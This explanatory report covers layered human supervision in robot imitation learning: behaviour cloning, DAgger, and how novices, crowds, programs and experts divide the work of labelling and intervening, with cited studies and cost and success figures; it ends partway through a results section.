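# Layered human supervision in robot learning: novices for routine feedback, experts for hard cases

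## What robots learn from people, and why expert time runs short

Layered supervision divides the work of teaching robots into levels. Programs or people with little training handle routine requests, and experts see only what the lower levels cannot handle well. The idea comes from robot learning, the branch of robotics in which a machine acquires a skill from recorded examples and feedback instead of from rules an engineer writes. Much of that teaching is slow and repetitive, and many published methods assume that a skilled person is available to do it.

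The robot learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what it senses (such as a camera image or the angles of its joints) into its next action (such as rotating the base by one degree). In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs resemble the right answers. In this report, a supervisor is any person or program that supplies those answers. An expert supervisor has long training on the task or the robot, and a novice is a person with little.

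People teach robots mainly through demonstrations, corrections and interventions. In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task by steering the robot by remote control (teleoperation), while a computer records each situation and the action the person chose. In a correction, a supervisor looks at a situation the robot reached while acting on its own and states what it should have done there. In an intervention, a person takes over from the robot or redirects it while it is working. All three produce labels, which are a supervisor's statements of the right action or answer for a given situation. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) also describes a lighter kind of input, evaluative feedback, in which the person only rates an attempt or picks the better of two. People can give this feedback without being able to perform the task,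 as long as they can judge it.

### Copying a person, and drifting off course

The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning. A person performs the task, say, fifty times, while a computer records the situation *s* together with the person's action *a* several times a second. A training algorithm then searches for the policy π whose outputs π(*s*) differ least, on average, from the recorded actions across all the demonstrations. The robot then runs the policy alone, using it to choose an action from each new sensor reading.

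Suppose a robot learns to lower its gripper onto a mug from fifty demonstrations. The demonstrator was skilled, so the gripper always came down within a centimetre of the handle. The trained policy is good too, but on one step it moves the gripper two millimetres too far left. The next camera image looks slightly different from the recordings, so the next action is a little worse, and the error grows to five millimetres, then fifteen. At three centimetres, the gripper is outside the area covered by the demonstrations. The data doesn't show how to recover from there, and the gripper misses the mug. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a low error on the recorded data does not guarantee that the robot completes the task.

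Researchers call the mismatch between the situations in the training data and the situations the robot reaches distribution shift, or covariate shift. They call the growth of small mistakes into large ones compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on this error. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at any one step, measured on situations like those in the demonstrations, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected number would be Tε. But one mistake can leave the robot unable to recover, so that every later step, up to T of them, is also wrong, and the worst case becomes T × Tε = T²ε. With a mistake rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 in the first case and up to 10 in the second.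 Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) covers continuous movements, the usual case with a robot arm. It proves that on some tasks, including some where disturbances die out by themselves, a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on recorded expert data makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), or that generate actions by a randomised process of removing noise (diffusion policies), did much better in the paper's simulations. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of possible situations also keep the problem small. How far a robot drifts therefore depends a good deal on the model and the data, and a current system can drift less than one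 from 2010.

### Labels for the places the robot goes

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues had a person teach a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Extra laps by the human driver did not improve the program's steering, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

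Their remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations. The robot then runs that policy, and the supervisor gives the right action for every situation the robot reaches, including those its mistakes lead to. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the cycle. The data therefore come to include the off-course situations that behaviour cloning lacks. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In theory, the worst case grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T², provided the supervisor could recover quickly from the policy's mistakes and some available policy can fit the accumulated labels well.

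DAgger takes more of the supervisor's time than demonstration does. A demonstrator produces labels by doing the job once. Under DAgger, the robot does the job and a person labels the situations it encountered. The improved policy then takes the robot into new situations, and the person has to start again. Each round in the racing game added about 1,000 labels, so the policy that stopped falling was trained on about 15,000. For a second game, Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues collected 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, using as the expert a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Welte and Rayyes remark that DAgger's expert was usually an algorithm because relabelling every sample would be too much work for a person, at least in robotics. Laskey (2018) calls the job "quite tedious" in the doctoral thesis *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*.

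Labels that are tedious to give can also be poor. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten Berkeley students teach a physical robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then extended that set in two separate ways, once with 40 more demonstrations and once with 40 retrospective corrections. To give a correction, the student watched a half-speed video of the robot's run and marked with a mouse what the robot should have done. Policies trained with the corrections succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for policies trained on demonstrations alone.

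Laskey and colleagues suspected two causes. The robot's own runs led it into awkward positions that needed complicated manoeuvres, which are harder to learn, and people also corrected it badly. They have direct evidence of the second cause from a pilot in which five of the students steered the robot through five runs each and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Although the pilot was small, the students all knew some robotics, which if anything should have made correcting easier. In addition, the gap between the two methods disappeared in simulations with a flawless programmed supervisor and a flexible model.

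### Who decides when a person steps in

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, put the trouble down to a lack of control. People steer well when they can see what each command does. DAgger either never executes their commands or keeps switching between person and policy, so that the steering seems to lag. In the human-gated version that Kelly and colleagues proposed, the person watches the robot run, takes full control on seeing danger, brings the robot back to safety and hands over again. Only the recovery yields labels. In their test on a full-size car, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back with a button. (They call the half-trained policy "the novice", a habit common in this literature and a trap for anyone reading about novice supervisors.)

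This is human-initiated intervention. In robot-initiated intervention, the robot requests help based on an estimate of its own uncertainty or risk. The choice affects staffing, because somebody has to watch the robot if people decide when to step in. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) notes that continuous watching effectively ties one expert to one robot. Its method calls for a person when the measured contact force departs from the predicted force, so one expert can cover several robots. This works only if the signal fires when something is wrong. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's corrections with the policy's actions instead of handing over control.

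Interventions are now common practice. Gao and colleagues divide interactive imitation learning, the family of methods that grew out of DAgger, by who starts the exchange, which can be an algorithm that queries an expert for labels, a robot that requests help, or a person who takes control. Each route trades off coverage, safety and expert effort differently. Welte and Rayyes report that most current methods let the person decide when to intervene. The clothes-folding system *DeMaVLA* (2026) works this way, and its developers use the falling rate of interventions to judge how much more teaching the robot needs. In *π*0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence combined tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with expert interventions and the robot's own practice. The resulting robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Practice can replace part of the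 teaching where success is easy to check, but people still record the demonstrations.

Recording demonstrations is slow. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, with two people working. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators spent 64 person-hours, including breaks and preparation, to get 24 hours of recordings. At those rates, ten thousand hours of demonstration would take between 27,000 and 43,000 person-hours. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) puts the labour at about $290 per usable hour in North America, with a range of $190 to $520, and cites a Chinese supplier's quote of about $117 for the full service. Not all of this work needs an expert. In *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026), one person steers the robot while a second resets the robot and the scene, and putting objects back on a table takes little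 skill.

### Four parts of expertise

Up to this point "expert" has meant somebody who is simply good at the job. For deciding who should do what, the word is too coarse. It covers at least four things:

- error rate, or how often the supervisor's labels are wrong;
- range, or how many kinds of situation the supervisor can handle, rare ones included;
- speed;
- cost and availability, meaning what an hour costs and whether the supervisor is there when the robot stops.

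A supervisor can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. The planning program that played Super Mario Bros. for Ross and colleagues made few errors and could provide thousands of labels, but it worked only in one simulated game whose internal state it could read. The students in the Berkeley study could steer the arm but could not reliably say, from a video, how they would steer it. Even a single person's error rate therefore depends on the kind of help the robot needs.

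The best measurements come from Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They used robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations whose makers graded the human operators as Better, Okay or Worse, and measured how many demonstrations from the Worse operators it took to match one from the Better. On a simulated task called Square, in which the robot places a nut on a rod, it took 1.55 when the robot had 25 seconds to finish and 1.11 when it had 100. Time made this difference because most of the deficit was slowness. The Worse operators' demonstrations lasted nearly twice as long, and the policies trained on them were slow as well. On a second task, Can, in which the robot moves a can between bins, the extra time helped much less, reducing the ratio only from 1.88 to 1.61, so there the Worse demonstrations mostly lowered the robot's success rate. A manager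 therefore couldn't tell from the grade "Worse" alone whether to expect a slower robot or one that fails more often.

Under the 25-second limit on Square, hiring the Worse operators instead of the Better ones saves money only if they earn less than a third as much per hour. The figures come from only two tasks and two operators in each grade, so the method of separating speed from success should apply more widely than the figures themselves.

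### Two forms of layered supervision

Layered supervision is meant to make use of these differences by sorting supervisors into levels, each a group with similar skill, cost and authority. It has two forms, staged and escalating.

In the staged form, cheap supervisors teach the robot first and experts refine the result. With the mug, novices might record the first few hundred grasps, and an expert might then spend an afternoon correcting the remaining failures. Laskey and other Berkeley researchers tried this in a 2016 grasping experiment.

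In the escalating form, each case starts at the lowest level and is passed up, or escalated, only if that level cannot settle it. For example, when a gripper halts over a mug lying on its side, a novice supervisor tries to steer it and calls the expert if that fails. An operation can use both staged teaching and escalation, but they have different risks. Staged teaching goes wrong if the expert cannot later undo what novices taught badly. With escalation, the expert never hears of a hard case if people at the lower level fail to recognise that it is beyond them.

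Similar terms are also used for arrangements unrelated to dividing work among supervisors. A robot's policy can have levels. For example, DexSkills, which Welte and Rayyes describe, builds long tasks for a robot hand from 20 primitive skills, and one person could have taught all of them. The "hierarchical supervisor" in Laskey's thesis is a single driving program with a layer of behavioural logic above its path and speed planners.

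An undivided crowd, in which many people contribute and nobody sorts out who should do what, is closer to layered supervision. The standard vocabulary encourages this lack of division. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the source of the data as one or more proficient agents, "collectively referred to as the expert". Guo and colleagues measured how much combining different operators' data can hurt performance. On the Square task, a set drawn half from Better operators and half from Worse operators needed 13% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate values predict. With 100 demonstrations and the 100-second limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, against 52% for policies trained on the Worse operators alone. In sets of 40 demonstrations, even mixing the two Better operators lowered success compared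 with using one of them, so weak operators cannot fully explain the harm from mixing.

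## Starting with cheap supervisors: the 2016 grasping experiment

To fill a warehouse order, a robot must often pick out one object while others block its way. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2016) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Robot grasping in clutter*. A planar arm (one that moves only in a flat plane) had to grasp a yellow cylinder among obstacles of varying shape and position. Programming this by hand is hard because nobody knows in advance how a pushed object will slide or turn, so the robot had to learn a policy that turns a camera image into a movement.

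Three levels of supervisor taught the robot. The lowest was a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. It was fast because it ignored the obstacles. Crowd workers recruited online formed the middle level. They watched videos and supplied the control values they thought the robot should have used. The top level was a human expert in the laboratory. With 160 expert demonstrations, the hierarchy raised the share of successful grasps from 55% to 90%.

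The published abstract doesn't give the order in which the levels taught, the number and price of the crowd's labels, the number of test grasps, or the exact training behind the 55% figure, all of which a reader would need to judge this result. The project page for *Hierarchy of Supervisors*, by Laskey, Pokorny and colleagues, calls the 160 demonstrations a "fixed budget", which implies that the comparison robot had the same 160 and no cheaper help. The abstract lists the levels from cheapest to most expensive, and a later paper by Laskey and colleagues describes the supervisors as "ranked by quality". Both descriptions are consistent with teaching in stages, but neither establishes the order in which the levels taught.

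The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the number of test grasps. If each policy had made 20 attempts, the scores would be 11 and 18 successes, with 95% confidence intervals of about 34% to 74% and 70% to 97%, which overlap slightly. With 100 attempts each, the intervals would be about 45% to 64% and 83% to 95%, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

### Labour outside the budget

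The experiment held only the expert demonstrations constant. The robot taught by the hierarchy had everything the other robot had, plus labels from the planner and the crowd, so it would be surprising if the extra teaching had made no difference. The result shows that cheap labels can add something to a fixed amount of expert work, which is useful to a laboratory with one expert and limited time, but it doesn't show that the hierarchy is cheaper. If the crowd's wages would have paid for another 80 expert demonstrations, the fair comparison would be with a robot trained on 240 expert demonstrations, which might also have reached 90%.

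It is also unclear which of the cheap levels helped. Only two of the three levels of supervision were human, and the planner may have done much of the teaching at almost no cost. A program that ignores obstacles can still teach the arm to find the cylinder and move towards it. Training a robot with only the planner and the expert would have shown what the crowd added, but the abstract reports no such comparison.

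There is some reason to doubt the crowd's labels, because the grasping experiment used a video interface similar to the one that gave the Berkeley students so much trouble in the later study by Laskey and colleagues. Laskey adds in the doctoral thesis that a person labelling a video can misjudge the size of a movement without noticing. Crowd workers watching videos online had the same difficulty and probably knew less about robots than the students did.

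Rough labels can still be useful if their errors are random. In a simulated grid world, Laskey and colleagues gave the robot a random label with probability 0.3. The robot needed more data but still reached the supervisor's level of performance, because the errors averaged out. The planner, however, fails to detect an obstacle every time, so more of its labels would only reinforce the mistake, and someone else has to correct it.

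### The case for teaching in order of cost

The best argument for putting cheap supervisors first is that, under DAgger, an early policy takes the robot into many situations that a competent one would never reach, and expert labels for those situations are largely wasted. When Laskey and colleagues plotted the robot's own runs in their object-separating task, they saw that the arm spent considerable time in parts of the workspace that would be of no use once it had learned the task. If a planner and a crowd first bring the robot to rough competence, the expert's corrections apply to situations the robot will encounter under the finished policy.

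Recent work on pretraining, in which a model learns from broad data before it learns the target task, gives indirect support. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained a robot in simulated kitchens in two stages. The first stage used 1,615 hours of synthetic demonstrations and 411 hours of human demonstrations, and the second used 208 hours of human demonstrations on 50 target tasks. With the first stage, the robot needed about a third as many target demonstrations to reach a given level of performance as it did without it. But this comparison does not separate the effect of the synthetic data from that of the 411 hours of human demonstrations.

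The benefit of a cheap first stage may disappear when the second stage is large. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, compared models with and without earlier training on robot data. Both followed the same curve and reached 60% after training on 10,000 demonstrations. The study calls this result partial because it covers only the largest dataset, and notes that pretraining may matter more with less data. A budget of 160 expert demonstrations is far smaller, so a cheap first stage could help more.

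Training can also start with the more expensive supervisor. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of programs that learn to choose among very many discrete options, describes a study in which researchers trained initial policies on an expensive expert's demonstrations, then used a simpler expert to enlarge the dataset. This order makes sense if a poor start is hard to repair later. The Berkeley result doesn't show which order works better, because the abstract mentions no trial of the same three levels in a different order.

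### No rule for passing cases up

The abstract describes no rule in the 2016 hierarchy for a crowd worker or the robot to judge an arrangement of objects too hard and send it to the expert. Nothing in the abstract shows that the crowd handles ordinary scenes while the expert gets the difficult ones. With no such rule described, there is also no escalation rate (the share of cases that go to experts) and no count of the cases that the crowd got wrong and should have passed on. The abstract does mention SHIV, an algorithm that limits how often a robot asks for labels, but SHIV only decides whether to ask a supervisor and doesn't choose which one.

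In *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Crowdsourced Action Fixes*, Forbes, Chung and colleagues did select cases, but they sent the hard ones to the crowd rather than to experts. The user gives one initial demonstration, and the robot searches for scenarios in which the demonstrated action would fail. The crowd supplies the fixes because the user's patience is limited.

### A supervisor who changes during training

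The closest theory to staged teaching is in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2019). Earlier analyses of DAgger assumed that the supervisor always gives the same label for the same situation. Balakrishna and colleagues allowed the supervisor's labels to change from round to round, as a person's do while learning to use the controls, provided the labels eventually converge.

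Let ψ₁, …, ψₙ be the supervisors in rounds 1 to *n*, where each ψ is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. In round *i*, the robot runs its current policy πᵢ, and ψᵢ labels the situations the robot reaches. Let *L*ᵢ(π, ψ) be the average squared difference between the actions of π and ψ over those situations. The difficulty is that the robot learns from all the supervisors in turn but is evaluated against the last one, ψₙ.

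The theory measures success by regret, which is the robot's total error minus the total error of some better alternative. Static regret compares the robot with the best single policy, chosen with hindsight and used in every round:

Σ *L*ᵢ(πᵢ, ψₙ) − min over π of Σ *L*ᵢ(π, ψₙ)

Dynamic regret is stricter about each round. It compares πᵢ with the best policy for the situations that the robot met in that round:

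Σ [*L*ᵢ(πᵢ, ψₙ) − min over π of *L*ᵢ(π, ψₙ)]

For both kinds, Balakrishna and colleagues prove the same inequality:

regret judged by ψₙ ≤ regret judged by each round's own supervisor + 4δ(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the average distance between the labels that ψᵢ and ψₙ would give in round *i*, and δ is the largest possible distance between two actions. The factor is 4δ because moving a label by a distance *d* changes a squared error by at most 2δ*d*, and the move affects both the robot's policy and the comparison policy.

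If the distances shrink towards zero, the last term grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For static regret, the first term also grows more slowly under DAgger and some similar methods, provided the error is a strongly convex function of the policy's parameters (roughly, a bowl with a single lowest point). The average static regret per round then goes to zero. For average dynamic regret to do the same, a small change in the policy must also cause only a small change in where the robot goes. Neural networks generally break the convexity assumption, but they learned well in the paper's experiments.

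The supervisor in those experiments was an algorithm, not a human. The algorithm, PETS, learns how the robot moves and then plans ahead, and it improved as the robot collected data. On a da Vinci surgical robot, the learned policy came to match PETS at reaching target positions, and took about 0.04 seconds of computing per run, compared with 0.78 for PETS. With two arms, the policy took longer to catch up. These results are good evidence that a robot can learn from an improving program, but weaker evidence that it can learn from a crowd and then an expert.

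### A crowd followed by an expert

In theory, a crowd followed by an expert easily meets the convergence condition. Suppose the crowd labels ten rounds, with labels that differ from the expert's by 0.1 on average, and one consistent expert labels the rest. With δ = 1, the crowd's rounds add at most 4 × 10 × 0.1 = 4 to the total regret, and the expert's rounds add nothing. The average regret is then at most 0.2 per round over 20 rounds and 0.004 over 1,000. These limits are loose, since a label that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of only 0.01.

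This arithmetic also shows that the theorem gives only limited support for cheap teaching. The crowd appears in it only as a penalty that fades. The inequality does not show that a robot that starts with a crowd does better than one taught by the expert throughout, so the case for starting cheaply has to come from prices and experiments. The penalty also takes many expert rounds to fade, and the arrangement is supposed to save those rounds. Gao and colleagues make a related point about DAgger's own bounds, which do not guarantee performance with finite data. A robot with 160 expert demonstrations may be far from the limit the theorem describes.

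Several other assumptions fit badly. The theory treats each round's supervisor as one fixed rule, but two crowd workers may label the same video differently. PETS was also somewhat random, without visible harm, but it was a single program. The theorem applies to labels on the robot's own runs, so it doesn't cover an expert who steers the robot through complete demonstrations. Balakrishna and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs require only that the supervisor converge, and that good task performance depends on a further, implicit assumption that the labels get better. The proofs would therefore still hold if a crowd converged on a shared bad habit.

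The condition fails if novices keep supervising indefinitely. In an escalating arrangement, they might always label 80% of cases. The penalty relative to the expert would then grow with every round, and its average would not shrink toward zero. The theorem would apply again if the whole arrangement were treated as a single unchanging supervisor, with novices for some situations and the expert for others, but the standard would then include the novices' mistakes.

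### When a bad start lasts

A policy can perform badly even with zero regret. Laskey and colleagues give the example of a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. A poor first policy takes the track. The supervisor marks that one decision as wrong, but from then on the car drives through the mud much as the supervisor would. Nearly all of its actions match the supervisor's labels, so its regret is low even though it loses the race.

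They prove that this can be permanent, using a toy example in which a robot makes three moves and can learn only "always left" or "always right". Left is the better first move, but if the robot goes right first, the correct next two moves are both right. If the first few demonstrations contain more rights than lefts, the robot learns "always right". The supervisor, who makes no mistakes, then labels each run left, right, right. Every new run therefore adds two labels for right and one for left, so the robot never changes its policy. Dynamic regret doesn't reveal the problem, because "always right" is the better of the two policies for the states this robot visits.

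The robot in the toy example is stuck partly because its model is simple. A policy that could learn "left first, then right if you are already on that branch" would escape, and modern networks can represent much more complex policies. The example still matters for staged teaching because the first stage determines where the expert's corrections will fall. In the proof, the chance of a bad start falls rapidly with more initial demonstrations because a good supervisor provides them. If they came from a planner that always picks the muddy track, more initial labels would make a bad start more certain. A sensible precaution is for the expert to give some complete demonstrations before correcting the robot's runs, since these demonstrations begin on the right road.

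## Dividing the work between novices and experts

When several levels of supervisors work at the same time instead of in stages, someone has to decide which requests novices may settle alone. The choice depends on how often novices get a kind of request wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does. The table orders the common kinds of help by the skill they usually need.

| Kind of help | What the supervisor must be able to do | What one mistake does |
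|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question ("Is the mug in the gripper?") | Recognise a result | Gives one attempt the wrong mark |
| Comparison ("Which of these is closer to finished?") | Judge progress towards a known goal | Sends the robot to practise in a less useful place |
| Noticing a failure and resetting the scene | Tell a stuck robot from a slow one, and put objects back | Calls an expert for nothing, or leaves a failure unattended |
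| Waypoint (a point on a map for the robot to drive to) | Foresee where the robot can go next | Leads the robot into worse trouble |
| Full teleoperation | Control every movement well enough to be worth copying | Puts a wrong action into the training data, and may break something |

How easy a task looks is only a rough guide to how well novices will do it. In *People Helping Robots Helping People* (2010), Sorokin, Berenson and colleagues had a household robot photograph unfamiliar objects and sent the pictures to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The workers outlined the objects, grouped the outlined pictures by object, and graded the 3D models that software built from them. Without any entry test, 77% of the outlines and 78% of the groupings were good. Grading a finished model from 1 to 10 seems like the easiest of the three tasks, yet 44% of those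 submissions were bad. Because judging work can be harder than doing it, the quality of novices' work needs to be checked separately for each task.

### Comparisons from a remote crowd

Comparisons from untrained people have helped train physical robots. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), two robots practised on their own while Mechanical Turk workers looked at pairs of situations on a web page and chose the one closer to the goal. A wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished living room using 453 comparisons from 40 people over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a table using 200 comparisons from 22 people in one hour.

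The answers train a model of the distance *d* from each situation to the goal. The model assumes that people pick situation *i* over situation *j* with probability

e^(−*d*ᵢ) / (e^(−*d*ᵢ) + e^(−*d*ⱼ))

For example, if *i* is at distance 1 and *j* at distance 2, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the distances until these probabilities fit the answers. The robot then chooses an intermediate target that is near the goal according to this model and reachable according to a second model, and practises getting there. It learns its movements from its own recordings, each labelled with the situation the robot actually reached. A wrong comparison therefore wastes some practice but never adds a wrong action to the training data. The choice of target is also partly random, which limits the effect of any single answer.

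Balsells and colleagues tested whether expertise mattered, using a simulated task in which a robot moves between rooms. They collected answers from a crowd of 66 non-experts, from 29 people who mostly worked in computing and robotics, from one non-expert, and from one person who knew the project well. The robot learned the task from each source and did no worse with the non-experts' answers. But almost anybody can see which of two positions is closer to a door, so the task was a weak test of expertise. Expertise might matter more in comparing two ways of holding a surgical needle.

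The crowd also did only part of the work. Both real robots started with about ten teleoperated demonstrations, and someone had to nudge the bowl out of a corner about once every half hour.

### Stepping in too early

Deciding when a robot needs help and where it should go next takes some knowledge of the robot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The robot's runs were recordings, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. Jiang and colleagues later ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to measure how much area the robot would have explored.

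Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups, often in response to an obvious sign such as a pause near a wall. People who knew more about robots gave the robot time to free itself. The experienced operators pointed it away from trouble more reliably. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage where it was likely to get stuck.

Expertise had moderate effects, measured by partial eta squared. This is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The values for expertise were 0.10 for timing, 0.071 for waypoint position and 0.085 for the area explored afterwards. The values for the choice of tunnel on the same measures were 0.31, 0.268 and 0.546. The larger effect of the situation is a good reason to divide work by type of case as well as by type of supervisor.

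The robot explored more after help from intermediate or experienced operators than it did alone, but there was no statistically significant difference after help from novices (p = 0.13). In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without help. Its only serious mistake there came near the end, when it turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored, and only a few participants noticed. A novice who steps in early on such a run interrupts a robot that is doing well.

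These results need some caution because there were only five experienced operators and the study grouped participants by self-reported experience. The statistics also appear to treat each person's four runs as independent. The 27 participants made 108 runs, and subtracting the 12 combinations of tunnel and experience leaves exactly the 96 error degrees of freedom that the study reports. Runs by the same person are usually alike, so the p-values (0.006 for timing, 0.037 for waypoints and 0.036 for area) probably overstate the evidence. A stricter analysis might leave only the timing result significant. Early intervention is also not always a fault, since waiting does little harm in a simulated tunnel but could let a real robot break a glass beaker.

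Letting supervisors choose their own work is risky because their confidence may not match their skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8, and intermediates at only 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating, but the novices among them were as confident as the experienced operators and helped the robot less. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, which would at least spare them from deciding when to intervene.

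### Demonstrations by laypeople

Experts would most like to hand over full teleoperation because it takes so many hours. In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let passers-by use it. After a tutorial of less than a minute, visitors moved a pair of small arms by hand, and the robot's arms copied the motion. Plexiglass kept people away from the robot, and an alarm sounded when the robot neared a collision. 231 people recorded 817 episodes, mostly while trying to get sweets.

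Policies trained on a simple mix of crowd and expert demonstrations did worse than policies trained on expert demonstrations alone on four of six tasks. Training on the mix first and then on just the expert data did better than expert data alone on four of six. The largest gain was in picking a sweet from a bin, where success rose from 20% to 40%. On a harder task with a jelly-bean dispenser, the score fell from 49 to 20 out of 100. Each success rate comes from 40 trials, so some of the differences are tiny. One of the four gains, from 37.5% to 42.5%, is two extra successes.

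The visitors also didn't stick to routine work. They spent about four times as long trying to open a sealed bag of sweets as picking the same sweets from an open bin, and 36% of all the time went on free play. Layered supervision needs novices to spend most of their time on routine work. Paid workers can be told to do this, but volunteers will probably drift towards whatever interests them. Using novices didn't free all of the experts' time either, because Mirchandani and colleagues went through the recordings by hand and marked each moment for task and quality.

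Laypeople may teach better if they can explain what they want as well as show it. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI, to teach a car to drive in a racing game. Half gave only demonstrations. The other half could also type instructions such as "Stay within the grey track", which a language model turned into the structure of the driving program. The demonstrations then set the numbers inside that structure, such as how sharply to steer.

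On the practice track, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, averaging 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without. The group with instructions used 44% less demonstration data, and its cars were 8 to 11 points faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions and with random disturbances to the controls.

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, each participant decided when the car was good enough to stop teaching it. When asked how well the cars would do on unseen tracks, the two groups gave similar ratings, although one group's cars were clearly better there. Laypeople could train a useful policy but couldn't tell how well it would cope with new conditions. The study had no expert group, so experts may be no better at predicting this. But experts know that a policy needs testing away from the practice track, so they should probably decide when to stop teaching.

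### Programs as the lowest level

For some tasks, a program is the cheapest supervisor. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to replace most of the human steering. A person demonstrates the task once and marks the parts of the movement that happen near an object. In each new scene, the program finds the object in the camera image, calculates how far it has moved and turned since the demonstration, and adjusts the recorded movement to match.

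The program then records nearly all of the remaining demonstrations. Once a first policy is ready, control switches randomly between the program and the policy, and the program's share shrinks each round. The half-trained policy never has control close to an object, where small errors matter most. A person watches throughout and takes over when the task is about to fail, for example when the program grips a cup at a bad angle.

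In two simulated and two real tasks, the share of actions people performed was nine to ten times smaller than with three standard methods, while average success rates differed by at most four percentage points. Participants' ratings of their own workload fell by more than half. In simulation, a policy trained on 80 demonstrations also outperformed the program, putting a basketball through a hoop 98% of the time compared with the program's 92%.

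These figures count the actions people performed, but the person who rarely steers still has to watch every run. If that person must also recognise a bad grip before the cup falls, the arrangement saves labour but requires just as much skill. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a novice could do the watching.

### Two people and twelve robots

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assign watching and steering the robots to different people. Two people supervise twelve robots that handle laboratory equipment, and each has a fixed role.

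The teleoperator sits at a virtual-reality station, and their only job is to take over robots and show them how to recover. This can take weeks or months to learn. To insert a test tube well, for example, the teleoperator must lift it high enough to clear the rack, slow down just before the hole, and do it the same way every time, because the robot will copy the habit.

The floor operator walks among the robots, watches them work and resets the scene after each attempt. When they see a robot in trouble, they press a key on a portable keyboard. The robot cancels its planned movements and waits, and its camera feed appears in the teleoperator's headset. The floor operator also sets up scenes in which the robot often fails, so that the teleoperator spends time on the most useful recoveries.

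A takeover model can also do the floor operator's job of detecting when a robot needs help. It is a vision-language model with two billion parameters that receives the robot's current observation and outputs 1 if a person should take over and 0 if not. It is trained on moments when the floor operator pressed the key, as examples of robots that need help, and on moments from normal runs, as examples of robots that don't. If the floor operator always steps in too early, as the novices did in the tunnel study, the model will learn to request a takeover too early. If the floor operator never notices a certain kind of failure, the model gets no examples of it.

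Zhai and colleagues regard the floor operator as the best judge of when to take over, because nobody else watches the policy for as many hours, so the operator is more than just the lower level of supervision. The role requires little steering skill but a good knowledge of how the robot fails. A new recruit could probably do the resets on the first day, but should not have sole charge of the takeover key until tests show that they can tell when to take over.

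### What the HELP results measure

After one or two rounds of training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks per hour as before. The table gives both measures, and its middle column shows what the last round achieved with human takeovers alone.

| Task | Before training | Last round, takeovers only | Last round, takeovers and the robot's own recordings |
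|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20%, 10 | 60%, 33 | 80%, 42 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30%, 13 | 60%, 25 | 90%, 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 35%, 14 | 70%, 28 | 95%, 37 |
| Set up a magnetic stirrer | 55%, 66 | 70%, 83 | 90%, 112 |

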